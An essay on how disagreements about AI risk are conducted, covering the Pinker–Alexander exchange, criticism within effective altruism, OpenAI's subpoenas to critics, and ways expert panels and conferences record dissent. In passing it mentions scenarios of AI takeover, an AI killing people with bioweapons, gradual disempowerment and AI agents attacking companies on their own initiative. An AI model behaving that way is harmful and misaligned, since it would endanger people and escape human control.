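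Many opinions have no single crux. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 32 that AI will cause a catastrophe, then hears five independent arguments that each double the odds. She ends up at even odds, or 50 percent. If a critic completely refutes one of the five, her estimate should fall to 33 percent, which is still alarming. So she isn't being stubborn when she says no single refutation would reassure her.

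In 2021 MIRI published long conversations in which Yudkowsky and other researchers argued about how hard alignment is. On LessWrong, *no77e's Shortform* called it a waste that nobody had used double crux systematically in them, because readers could have learned exactly where the participants disagreed. That seems right, but knowing this might not have brought much agreement. Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did look for cruxes, and even the best one would have done little to reduce their disagreement.

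### Separating a claim from its author

Another norm is to judge a claim by the evidence for it, whatever its author's motives. An author's professional position, like his financial interests, matters mainly when he asks people to take his word. Ball was dismayed that so few journalists had looked into where Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings came from, and thought most had assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He was right to object to that assumption, but he also stressed that Coxon was a junior researcher. Marcus, who also doubts the extinction claim, called a similar description ("entry-level") absurd, given Coxon's time on a technical team at OpenAI.

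The norm is hard to follow when people identify with a side. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed it, and many people who work on AI policy criticised it. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the dispute as a sign of an identity-based conflict between people most concerned with AI's existing effects and those most concerned with its possible future risks. In such a conflict, people can treat an objection as a sign of its author's group instead of answering it.

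An earlier dispute about Pinker shows how quickly an argument can turn from evidence to motives. His book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) has a chapter that plays down existential threats. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter*, by the philosopher Émile Torres, identified at least two quotations whose original meaning conflicted with the way Pinker used them. Readers could check this against the sources. But Torres also wrote an article for Salon that ended by inviting readers to search the book for errors that Pinker had "perhaps intentionally concealed". The blog Why Evolution Is True, which carried Pinker's response, was no more careful about motives. Its post *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019) introduced Torres as someone who seemed to have a grudge against the New Atheists, a group of writers hostile to religion.

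In a comment on *Critique of Existential Threats Chapter in Enlightenment Now*, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum praised Torres for tracking down the original sources but thought the essay was not charitable or warm enough to work in public. He believed that Pinker was mostly on the same side and would be open to a more balanced discussion if it began on good terms.

### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

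By 2026 Pinker and Scott Alexander had been disagreeing about AI for years. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson, a computer scientist, recalls a 2022 email discussion about what larger language models would be able to do. Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by the blunders of OpenAI's GPT-3, while Alexander and Aaronson were more impressed by its abilities. Pinker mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the debate replied that Pinker had not understood the other side. People who warn about AI mostly rely on instrumental convergence, which does not require an AI to enjoy power. Another commenter thought Pinker might never have read about it.

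Pinker criticised both the argument and the people making it in remarks quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). His complaint that they build long chains of abstract reasoning and add one dubious assumption after another is an objection to the argument, since every uncertain step makes the conclusion less likely. He also wrote that they share a bad habit, "not to mention membership", with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities, but membership has no bearing on whether their reasoning is sound.

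On 20 September 2026, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough calling people like him "paranoid and preposterous", and challenged Pinker to debate him anywhere, at any time. Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* gives the stakes as $5,000 against $1,000 in its list of links. In another post that day, Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI only because they are male, or can't be trusted because of their "unconventional lifestyles". These posts were about Pinker's conduct rather than AI.

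Pinker refused six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) argued that formal debates with an audience vote are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He said they reduce a complicated question to two sides and reward clever put-downs, and that the result depends on who buys a ticket. He had done only one, in which Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling his hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he didn't think anyone had learned much. He considered bets useful but said they should be about checkable predictions, not about which speaker an audience prefers.

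He apologised for any inadvertent offence, praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, and said he had never called him names. He still thought most of the doom scenarios preposterous, but said attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. His reply answers the charge that he had insulted Alexander personally, but is a weaker answer to the charge that he had belittled people who fear AI, because a writer can insult a group without naming anyone in it.

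The letter also contained arguments and concessions. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, Pinker admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release products so recklessly. He took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and called for careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander, who put the chance of extinction at 20 percent, wanted better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. They therefore agreed on some next steps. Pinker wrote that they agreed on almost everything, which was gracious, but a list of the AI policies they both supported would have been more useful. A joint list from 2025 does this for *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*.

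Alexander replied on 6 October and conceded that in-person debates are "confrontational and bad for truth-seeking". He said he had proposed one because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable. He wanted to read Pinker's own words to him on a stage and ask "Really?" after each sentence. He also felt a little bad that podcasters and debating societies had pestered Pinker with offers to host.

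Alexander answered Pinker's arguments first and left his complaints about Pinker's honour for afterwards. A reader who cares only about AI can stop before the complaints, and Pinker can't say that Alexander complained instead of answering. Alexander also quoted the argument he was answering, which is a simple way to avoid both straw men and unwanted steelmen.

Pinker's first argument was that intelligence is not a single quantity that people can extrapolate upwards. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point the models will surpass humans. He accepted that progress will level off eventually, but said nobody has a good argument for expecting this to happen just below the human level. He added that abilities tend to go together in people, other animals and AI models, since the models that translate best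 also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts.

This is a good answer to the claim that a system is merely good at some problems and bad at others, although current models remain much more uneven than people. Pinker also argued that a mind can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Steady improvement from one GPT to the next does not show how much a very intelligent system could work out without experiments, so that argument needs its own reply.

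Alexander also listed Pinker's failed predictions. In 2023, for instance, Pinker pointed out that the AI of the day could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Bringing this up is fair because Pinker's theory of intelligence led him to expect less progress than there was. Alexander also called him "stubborn", which adds nothing to the evidence.

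Pinker's long answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), came out on 23 November. Quillette, which published both of his pieces, gives its reading time as 52 minutes, compared with eight for the first. Pinker titled the opening section "Really? *Really?*", a taunt of Alexander's. He began with a passage from *AI 2027*, co-written by Alexander, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. He then cited Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, which range from one in five to one in three.

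Quoting an opponent's published scenario and numbers is fair, and Pinker noted that the authors' median dates were later than 2027. His handling of the dates could still mislead. He wrote that Alexander had given no dates for extinction, but that 2027, then about six weeks away, was the authors' most likely year. They meant the year AI would reach human level, and in the passage Pinker quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030. If Pinker had restated the forecast and checked it with Alexander, as Rapoport's first rule suggests, they would probably have caught this.

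So both men agreed that a live debate is a poor way to find the truth, and in nine weeks of writing they produced several arguments that readers can check. Alexander wanted a stage for the accountability, since a speaker can't ignore an awkward question as easily as a writer can. The bets Pinker suggested on checkable predictions would provide some of that accountability. If they had bet in 2022 on whether the next models would get past GPT-3's blunders, Alexander would have won, and the result would have been clear without an audience. Pinker objected to contests rather than to talking, and four days after his long answer he appeared as a guest in Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*.

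Private correspondence may do better than either. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania published an email discussion with Pinker and said that it and a conversation with the economist Robin Hanson had shifted his views quite a bit. However, he had already written an article about diminishing returns to intelligence, so he was already moving toward Pinker's view.

### How effective altruists received a critique

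Critics may have more to lose than Pinker did. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, published the paper *Democratising Risk*. They argued that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method and relied too heavily on what they called the techno-utopian approach, which ties the subject to a particular moral philosophy and to hopes for advanced technology. Many of the people they criticised, and many who might fund their future work, were effective altruists.

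Cremer then described on the Effective Altruism Forum how colleagues had treated her and Kemp. The published paper was version 28, and more than 20 people had reviewed it. Cremer and Kemp had chosen about half of the reviewers because they expected scepticism from them. Many reviewers argued with care and improved the paper. Others accused the two of bad intentions or poor scholarship. Some, including senior scholars, tried to stop them from publishing, largely for fear of offending funders. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors. Other effective altruists thanked them privately and asked to remain anonymous.

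This is one side's account, and a critic can't be a neutral judge of whether complaints about her scholarship were fair. Cremer said that they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified, but even mistaken fears can silence people, as the survey of psychology professors suggests. Her claim that reviewers demanded far more proof from their paper than from orthodox ones describes the kind of double standard Martin looks for, and someone could test it by comparing the reviews.

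The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, replied in the comments. He said he was on holiday and had only skimmed the paper, that it pained him to hear what they had been through, and that he would like to fund detailed critical work. Another commenter admired how undefensive this was. The reply was kind and practical, but having only skimmed the paper, MacAskill couldn't yet answer its arguments.

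In 2022 effective altruists ran a contest for criticism of their own movement, which drew 341 entries and paid out $120,000. The two top prizes went to technical work, one entry on the model that the charity evaluator GiveWell used to compare charities and the other a review of a well-known forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Mowshowitz objected that the contest's rules took most of the movement's basic assumptions for granted, so the critics who disagreed most had the least chance of winning. In *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*, Alexander thought that people find specific criticism painful but enjoy hearing that their whole movement is flawed, because it doesn't commit them to anything.

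Both concerns are reasonable. Prizes are a good way to pay for criticism that experts can check, such as a report of an error in a model. Cremer had instead asked for changes such as protection for whistleblowers, open funding decisions and less dependence on a few rich donors. Only the people who control the money can carry out such a proposal, even if a judge awards it $20,000. Weeks after the organisers announced the winners, Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed, and the movement lost one of its largest sources of funds.

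### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

Critics of a company can also face legal costs. In 2025, Musk was suing OpenAI to stop it from becoming a more conventional business. NBC News reported that October that OpenAI's lawyers in the case had sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised the company. One was Encode, a small group that had campaigned for California's SB 53. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had delivered the subpoena to his home at dinner time. It covered his private messages with state legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

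Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that subpoenas are normal in litigation. He said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode denied that Musk had funded it.

OpenAI could fairly ask about Musk's money, since the group has taken part in his lawsuit, but it is much harder to see why the company needed Calvin's correspondence about a state bill. The demand resembles Congressman Barton's letter to Michael Mann, except that a subpoena has legal force. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, wrote publicly that the episode did not "seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. A small non-profit has to pay a lawyer to answer even a subpoena it is entitled to resist, so other groups may decide criticising a large company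 is not worth the expense.

### Experiments on personal attacks and tone

Personal attacks are tempting because they work. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (2018), Ralph Barnes and colleagues gave scientific claims to 439 students and, in a second experiment, to 199 adults. Each claim came with a criticism of the evidence, the scientist or both. Attacks on the scientist could lower people's opinion of the claim about as much as attacks on the evidence did, and alleging a conflict of interest could lower it as much as alleging fraud.

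The participants may have been reasonable, since they knew little about each claim and had to rely partly on the scientist's honesty. The finding is still worrying for debates about AI, where a critic can accuse almost anyone of a conflict of interest. If such an accusation does as much damage as proof of fraud, each side can discredit the other without examining its arguments.

For *Conversational receptiveness* (2020), Michael Yeomans, Julia Minson and colleagues trained an algorithm to recognise language that shows a willingness to engage with opposing views. People who write this way acknowledge what the other person said, point out where they agree, hedge their claims and prefer positive statements to flat denials. A sceptic might tell someone warning about AI risk, "I see why the attack on Hugging Face worries you, and I agree that the monitoring was poor, but better engineering might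 have prevented it." A less receptive way to make the same objection would be, "That's wrong, because the monitoring was obviously bad."

In one study, government executives discussed divisive policies with each other. They thought better of partners who used more receptive language and were more willing to have them as teammates or advisers. On Wikipedia, conversations between editors that began receptively were less likely to end in personal attacks. This could be partly because friendlier people both open conversations receptively and avoid personal attacks. But in an experiment, people who followed a short recipe for receptive writing produced messages that readers on the other side found more persuasive. That is encouraging, though readers can find a message persuasive without changing their minds.

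The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness did not predict how receptive their partners found them. People are apparently poor judges of how they sound to an opponent. So Pinker could sincerely believe that he had attacked only ideas while Alexander heard years of insults. Writers could ask someone from the other side to read a draft before publishing.

One of the paper's authors was Francesca Gino. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 after concluding that she had manipulated data in other studies, which she denies. Readers have to take experimental data on trust, so her record is a reason to want an independent team to repeat the work.

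Advice about tone is for people giving an opinion, and it does harm when others use it as an excuse to ignore them. Cremer asked readers to object to the paper's arguments, not its perceived tone. People who have lost friends over a criticism may not manage to sound warm, but their criticism could still be right.

### When to stop replying

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they write that they want to engage with people who say this work will destroy the world, but that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text to respond to. Their complaint has some basis, since critics who refute one extinction scenario often hear that the real argument is a different one. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum accused them of "logical rudeness" for accepting only empirical evidence.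 The philosopher Peter Suber coined the term for ways of protecting a position from criticism instead of answering it.

Both sides could avoid some of this by naming the text or claim they are answering and saying what would count as a successful reply. A critic who has received a good answer should acknowledge it before raising a new objection. If he won't, the other side has less reason to continue the exchange.

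Objections are also becoming easier to produce. In *AI #156 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi discusses an employment lawyer who used to receive grievances about as long as an email. She now sees some of about 30 pages, and she suspects people write them with AI. He suggests using AI to shorten them. That would help with length, but somebody still has to decide whether the objection is good.

A safety organisation can save the most time by answering each distinct argument once instead of replying to every critic. Suppose it receives 200 objections a year, which repeat 20 distinct arguments, and a careful answer takes two working days. Answering every objection separately would take 400 working days, while publishing one answer to each argument would take 40. If AI increased the objections to 2,000 without adding any new arguments, the organisation would still need only 20 answers. Sorting the objections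 by argument, at five minutes each, would take about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks.

An organisation is most likely to be unfair when it sorts new objections from repeats, because a tired reader will mistake an unfamiliar objection for one he has heard before. It could ask someone who sympathises with the critics to check a random sample of the objections it has put aside as repeats. It should also reopen a question when the evidence changes. For example, a 2024 answer to the claim that AI agents would never attack real companies on their own initiative needed rewriting after July 2026. If agents then behaved well for several years, a sceptic could fairly ask for a new reply.

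An individual has less of a duty to answer strangers than an organisation does. After two decades of mostly open comments on his blog, Aaronson (2026) now treats each comment by default as a private message, which he doesn't promise to publish or answer. That is his right, and his critics can write elsewhere. A frontier lab has a stronger duty to reply, because its decisions affect people who never agreed to them and because it can afford the staff. It may stop answering a critic who repeats a point it has already answered in public. But it would need much stronger grounds to call him harmful, such as his meeting the criteria for detrimental dissent, and it has no good reason to make him pay for a lawyer.

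## Recording dissent in expert reports and at conferences

A critic who has had a careful answer may still disagree. If the critic is one of several experts writing a report together, the group has to decide whether to tell readers about the disagreement. Suppose ten experts must tell a government how likely AI agents are to cause a major power cut within five years. Eight give estimates between 5 and 15 percent. The other two say 40 percent, because they think electricity companies are connecting agents to their control systems faster than their colleagues realise. The ten could write any of three reports.

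| What the report contains | What the government reads | The drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Only what everyone accepts | The chance is at least 5 percent | Nobody learns that two members think it far higher |
| The range of views | Estimates run from 5 to 40 percent | Nobody learns how many members hold each view, or why |
| A majority text with named dissents | The chance is about 10 percent, but two members say 40 because of what electricity companies are doing | Readers may give two people as much weight as eight |

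The last report is the most useful, because the government can go and check how fast the companies are connecting agents.

### The case for a visible minority

In 1956 a panel of geneticists advised the US National Academy of Sciences on atomic radiation. They agreed on roughly how much mutation different doses would cause, but not on how uncertain the figures were or how to calculate them. They left these disagreements out, apparently because they feared losing their authority, according to historical research by John Beatty that the philosopher Finnur Dellsén recounts in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*.

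Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, argue that this fear is mistaken. In their view, a scientific panel gets its authority from the quality of its discussion, and a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt the panel. A minority that the others cannot dismiss improves the discussion, while a demand for unanimity harms it by giving members a reason to stop arguing early and hide their remaining disagreements.

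They recommend what they call deliberative acceptance, in which members agree on what the group will say but keep their own opinions. The two dissenters in the example could accept 10 percent as the panel's answer, confirm that the others took their argument seriously, and add that they still believe the answer is 40 percent. Readers would then know that the people who lost the argument thought it was fair, which the majority can't credibly tell them. This works only if the dissenters are also free to say that it was unfair.

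The usual case for consensus is that trained people who see the same evidence should reach the same conclusion, so any remaining disagreement suggests bias or too little effort. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, answer it with an experiment by Silberzahn and colleagues, who gave 29 teams of analysts the same football data and asked whether referees showed more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, so competent people can evidently disagree about the same data.

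The philosopher Haixin Dang argues in *Minority Reports* (2023) that a group without consensus should publish a minority report alongside the majority's, because a majority report alone can hide conflicting lines of evidence. She considers the objections that this would divide the group, give fringe views a platform or let elites capture the process. The worry about fringe views is serious in AI, where experts disagree about which views are fringe. But only members of the panel could write a minority report, and whoever chose them has already judged them competent.

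### What a non-expert should infer from disagreement

Dellsén argues that climatologists' disagreement about whether warming recently paused is a reason to trust them about its cause, whereas some climate sceptics treat it as a reason for distrust. Experts may agree on a claim because the evidence convinced each of them, or because they followed one another. Followers would probably agree on neighbouring questions too, so disagreement on those questions suggests that the experts think for themselves.

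Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80 percent chance that experts' agreement on a claim is justified by their evidence. Suppose also that the experts would disagree on related questions 60 percent of the time if their agreement is justified, and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. Learning that they do disagree on those questions triples the odds that their agreement is justified, from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1, and so raises the probability to about 92 percent. Learning that they agree on those questions too would halve the odds to 2 to 1, or about 67 percent. Dellsén proves that disagreement on related questions adds support exactly when it is more likely among experts whose agreement is justified than among experts whose agreement isn't. He can't prove that this is usually so, but he finds it plausible, since a group that accepts one claim on poor evidence probably accepts others just as easily.

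One objection is that experts who disagree can't all be reasoning well. Dellsén replies that they may have different evidence or background assumptions. Even if some are irrational, the rational ones still accept the claim that everyone agrees on.

His argument covers only questions in the same field, and other evidence can outweigh it. The argument fits the joint statement by the teams behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* well. The two teams expect very different futures, so their shared view that nobody has solved alignment is more credible than if only one of them held it. The argument can't help with the question of extinction, because experts have no consensus on that question for it to support.

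Dellsén (2021), in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, considers people who reject the agreed claim itself, such as the roughly 3 percent of climate scientists who do not endorse the view that human activity is partly responsible for global warming. He argues that for a layperson, a consensus with some dissenters is often stronger evidence than unanimity. For example, if 100 experts judged independently, each with a 97 percent chance of accepting a true theory, all 100 would accept it only about 5 percent of the time, whereas 100 people copying a leader would always be unanimous. But if a claim is so easy to check that nobody competent could get it wrong, we should expect unanimity.

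### How people react to disagreement in experiments

Members of the public don't always reason as Dellsén recommends. In a survey experiment with Americans, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) found that even a modest amount of scientific dissent reduced support for environmental policy. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice's 2020 review of experiments on scientific uncertainty found that news of disagreement among experts often had negative effects, while technical uncertainty, such as a margin of error, usually had neutral or positive ones. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported the same year that giving a numerical range instead of a single figure lowered trust only slightly, including among readers of the BBC's website.

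The geneticists of 1956 therefore had some reason to worry. But the experiments mostly test disagreement about the main claim, not about related ones, and they measure reactions within minutes. Hiding a disagreement may do more harm later, when somebody reveals it. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues tested something similar in 2022. They told people about a new COVID-19 vaccine, either with complete certainty or with the uncertainties included, and then gave them conflicting information. People who had read the certain version lowered their opinion of the vaccine more.

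A panel can probably limit the damage by stating separately what its members agree on and what they dispute, and by giving a range when they dispute a number.

### The climate panel's rules

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has dealt with this problem since 1988, and its rules, as amended in October 2013, cover disagreement at every stage of a report (IPCC, 2013).

1. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. The elected bureau of each working group chooses the authors, aiming for a range of scientific views as well as a mix of regions, experience and gender.
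2. While drafting, lead authors must identify "disparate views for which there is significant scientific or technical support" and give the arguments for them. They must also record valid views that they can't reconcile with the consensus.
3. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review a second draft.
4. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who did not write it. They make sure that the authors consider every substantive comment, and that an annex describes any significant scientific differences that remain.
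5. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line and consult the main authors to keep it consistent with the chapters. They accept the chapters without debating each line.
6. The delegates must do their best to reach consensus. If they can't, the IPCC's governing principles require them to explain the differing views and, on request, record them. Scientific differences belong in the report, and differences over policy or procedure in the record of the meeting.
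7. After accepting the report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses.

The last step gives reviewers a written answer that anyone can read, which most critics of AI companies never get. The process is weakest where the lead authors decide which views are valid or have significant support, because they often hold the consensus view that the dissenter is challenging. Review editors can press them, but the lead authors remain responsible for the final text.

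The IPCC's protocol for correcting errors excludes differences of opinion, so a dissenter who loses can't reopen the question by calling the outcome an error. If someone reports a factual mistake and the authors deny it, a small review group examines the passage. If the dispute continues, it goes to at least three experts who had no part in the report. If the authors accept that there is an error but the correction remains in dispute, the IPCC posts a notice called a "Contested Erratum".

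According to De Pryck and Hulme, participants rarely use their right to a minority report on the IPCC's summaries. One reason may be the IPCC's idea of consensus, which Beatty, in *Consensus*, explains is less about everyone agreeing than about nobody openly objecting. That leaves readers unsure how far the members agree, since someone who stays silent at the end of a long meeting may be convinced or just tired. Readers would learn more from an anonymous vote on the main conclusions. De Pryck and Hulme think that voting, formal collection of expert judgements and minority reports may be the only way for the IPCC to keep its authority as it moves into questions of policy and values.

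Line-by-line approval also lets governments influence the wording. *Governmental Approval* quotes John Houghton, who helped to lead the IPCC's early reports, as saying in 2007 that nobody had changed the summaries for political or ideological reasons, but social scientists have increasingly challenged that view. If a procedure treats a minister's dislike of a sentence about his country's emissions as scientific dissent, it may weaken a sound conclusion.

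### Whether the procedure favours cautious wording

In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues compared IPCC predictions with what happened. In 2001 the panel predicted an average sea level rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. The panel's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that melting permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. The panel did better on temperature. Its first report predicted too much warming, and the next three were about right.

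Brysse and colleagues call the pattern "erring on the side of least drama". They blame scientists' preference for restraint more than the IPCC's rules. The climatologist James Hansen also blamed the need for consensus. He thought the sea-level projections in the 2007 report were too low because the panel had discounted new, uncertain work on how ice sheets break up. A writer on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) found the theory about drama unconvincing and thought the examples showed a preference for numbers over qualitative reasoning, which would also explain why the panel gave little weight to ice-sheet breakup when nobody could yet model it.

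A named dissent would have helped, whichever explanation is right. Two or three glaciologists could have written that the ice might move much faster than the models allowed, and coastal planners could have decided for themselves how much to worry.

A report on AI could understate the risks or overstate them. If every member can block a sentence, the least worried will strike out alarming claims and the most worried will strike out reassuring ones, leaving a report that is vague rather than mild. A preference for quantitative evidence could also put both sides at a disadvantage, because those who warn of danger rely heavily on arguments about systems that don't exist yet, and sceptics rely heavily on a general sense of how slowly institutions change.

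### The International AI Safety Report

The closest equivalent for AI is a regular review of the evidence, which the nations attending a summit held by the British government at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned. For *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a member of the advisory panel (Bengio, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed. The nominees gave Bengio only technical feedback, and the independent experts he led had full discretion over the content.

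No government can delete a sentence from the International AI Safety Report, as a delegate at the IPCC might try to, and the experts can finish a new edition within about a year. But an adviser who disagrees has no vote to withhold and depends more on the chair's fairness. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, is well known for warning about AI risks, so sceptics have a particular interest in how he handles objections.

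The procedures described on the British government's page *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* require the report to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. The January 2025 edition does this on the chance of people losing control of AI within several years: "Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", and others think the chance is modest but deserves attention because the harm would be so great. This is fair to all of them, but the edition is the second kind of report in the table because it doesn't show how many experts hold each view.

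An earlier edition, the interim report of May 2024, has a short section of differing views in which Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's representative, objected to the report's tone. He thought the language made humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's influence on policymakers. His objection took up a few lines and did no visible harm to the report's standing.

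Future editions could offer every adviser the same opportunity, with 300 words each to name the passage they dispute and give their evidence, and a reply from the writers printed underneath. Even if all 32 nominees used all 300 words, their objections would total fewer than 10,000 words. US nuclear regulators already let staff who refuse to approve a document attach their reasons to it.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, issued a preliminary report in July. The General Assembly's resolution of August 2025 provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity and disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and one co-chair must come from a developing country. The panel's yearly report should inform policy without prescribing it. These rules bring in people likely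 to disagree, but they don't ensure that readers learn what the members disagreed about. The panel would benefit from something like the IPCC's duty to record differing views, especially since Bengio helps lead both of the main international reports on AI.

### Position papers at AI conferences

Most AI researchers will never sit on an international panel, but they can submit a paper to a conference. Conference reviewers look for new results, however, and a dissenter's argument that the field is heading in the wrong direction may contain none. In 2024, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) opened a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view about what the community should think or do. NeurIPS followed in 2025.

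The organisers ask reviewers to judge whether the paper states a clear position on an important topic, supports it with evidence and reasoning, and is likely to start a productive discussion. Reviewers don't have to agree with the conclusion. In 2025 ICML also required authors to discuss credible opposing views, which makes it harder for a paper to get accepted by attacking a straw man.

ICML accepted 75 of 286 position papers in 2024, or 26 percent, about the same share as in its main track. NeurIPS accepted fewer than one in ten in the first year of its position paper track. That low rate doesn't show intolerance of dissent, because a new track may attract many hurried essays, and the organisers could have been just as strict with popular opinions.

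In 2025 ICML's position paper track accepted one paper arguing that humanity faces existential risk from gradual disempowerment and another urging researchers to stop treating AGI as their guiding goal. The first argues that as AI replaces people, they could lose control of their economies and governments bit by bit, without any sudden takeover. Many reviewers would probably reject one of these two conclusions, so the track can evidently publish views from opposite sides, though two papers can't show that it treats the sides equally.

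The organisers could find out by asking each reviewer for two scores, one for the quality of the argument and one for their agreement with its conclusion. If, among papers with the same quality score, the track accepted 40 percent of those whose reviewers agreed and 15 percent of those whose reviewers didn't, agreement would be affecting decisions that should depend on quality. This test would miss some bias, since reviewers may sincerely see more flaws in arguments they dislike, as Mahoney's psychologists did. Organisers could reduce that problem by giving every paper at least one reviewer who accepts its conclusion and one who rejects it.

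Having a paper accepted at a conference gives a dissenter a hearing but doesn't guarantee a reply. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* has long published a major article together with a dozen or more short commentaries and the author's response. An AI conference could do the same for a few position papers a year by inviting commentaries from the critics most likely to disagree and printing the whole exchange in its proceedings.
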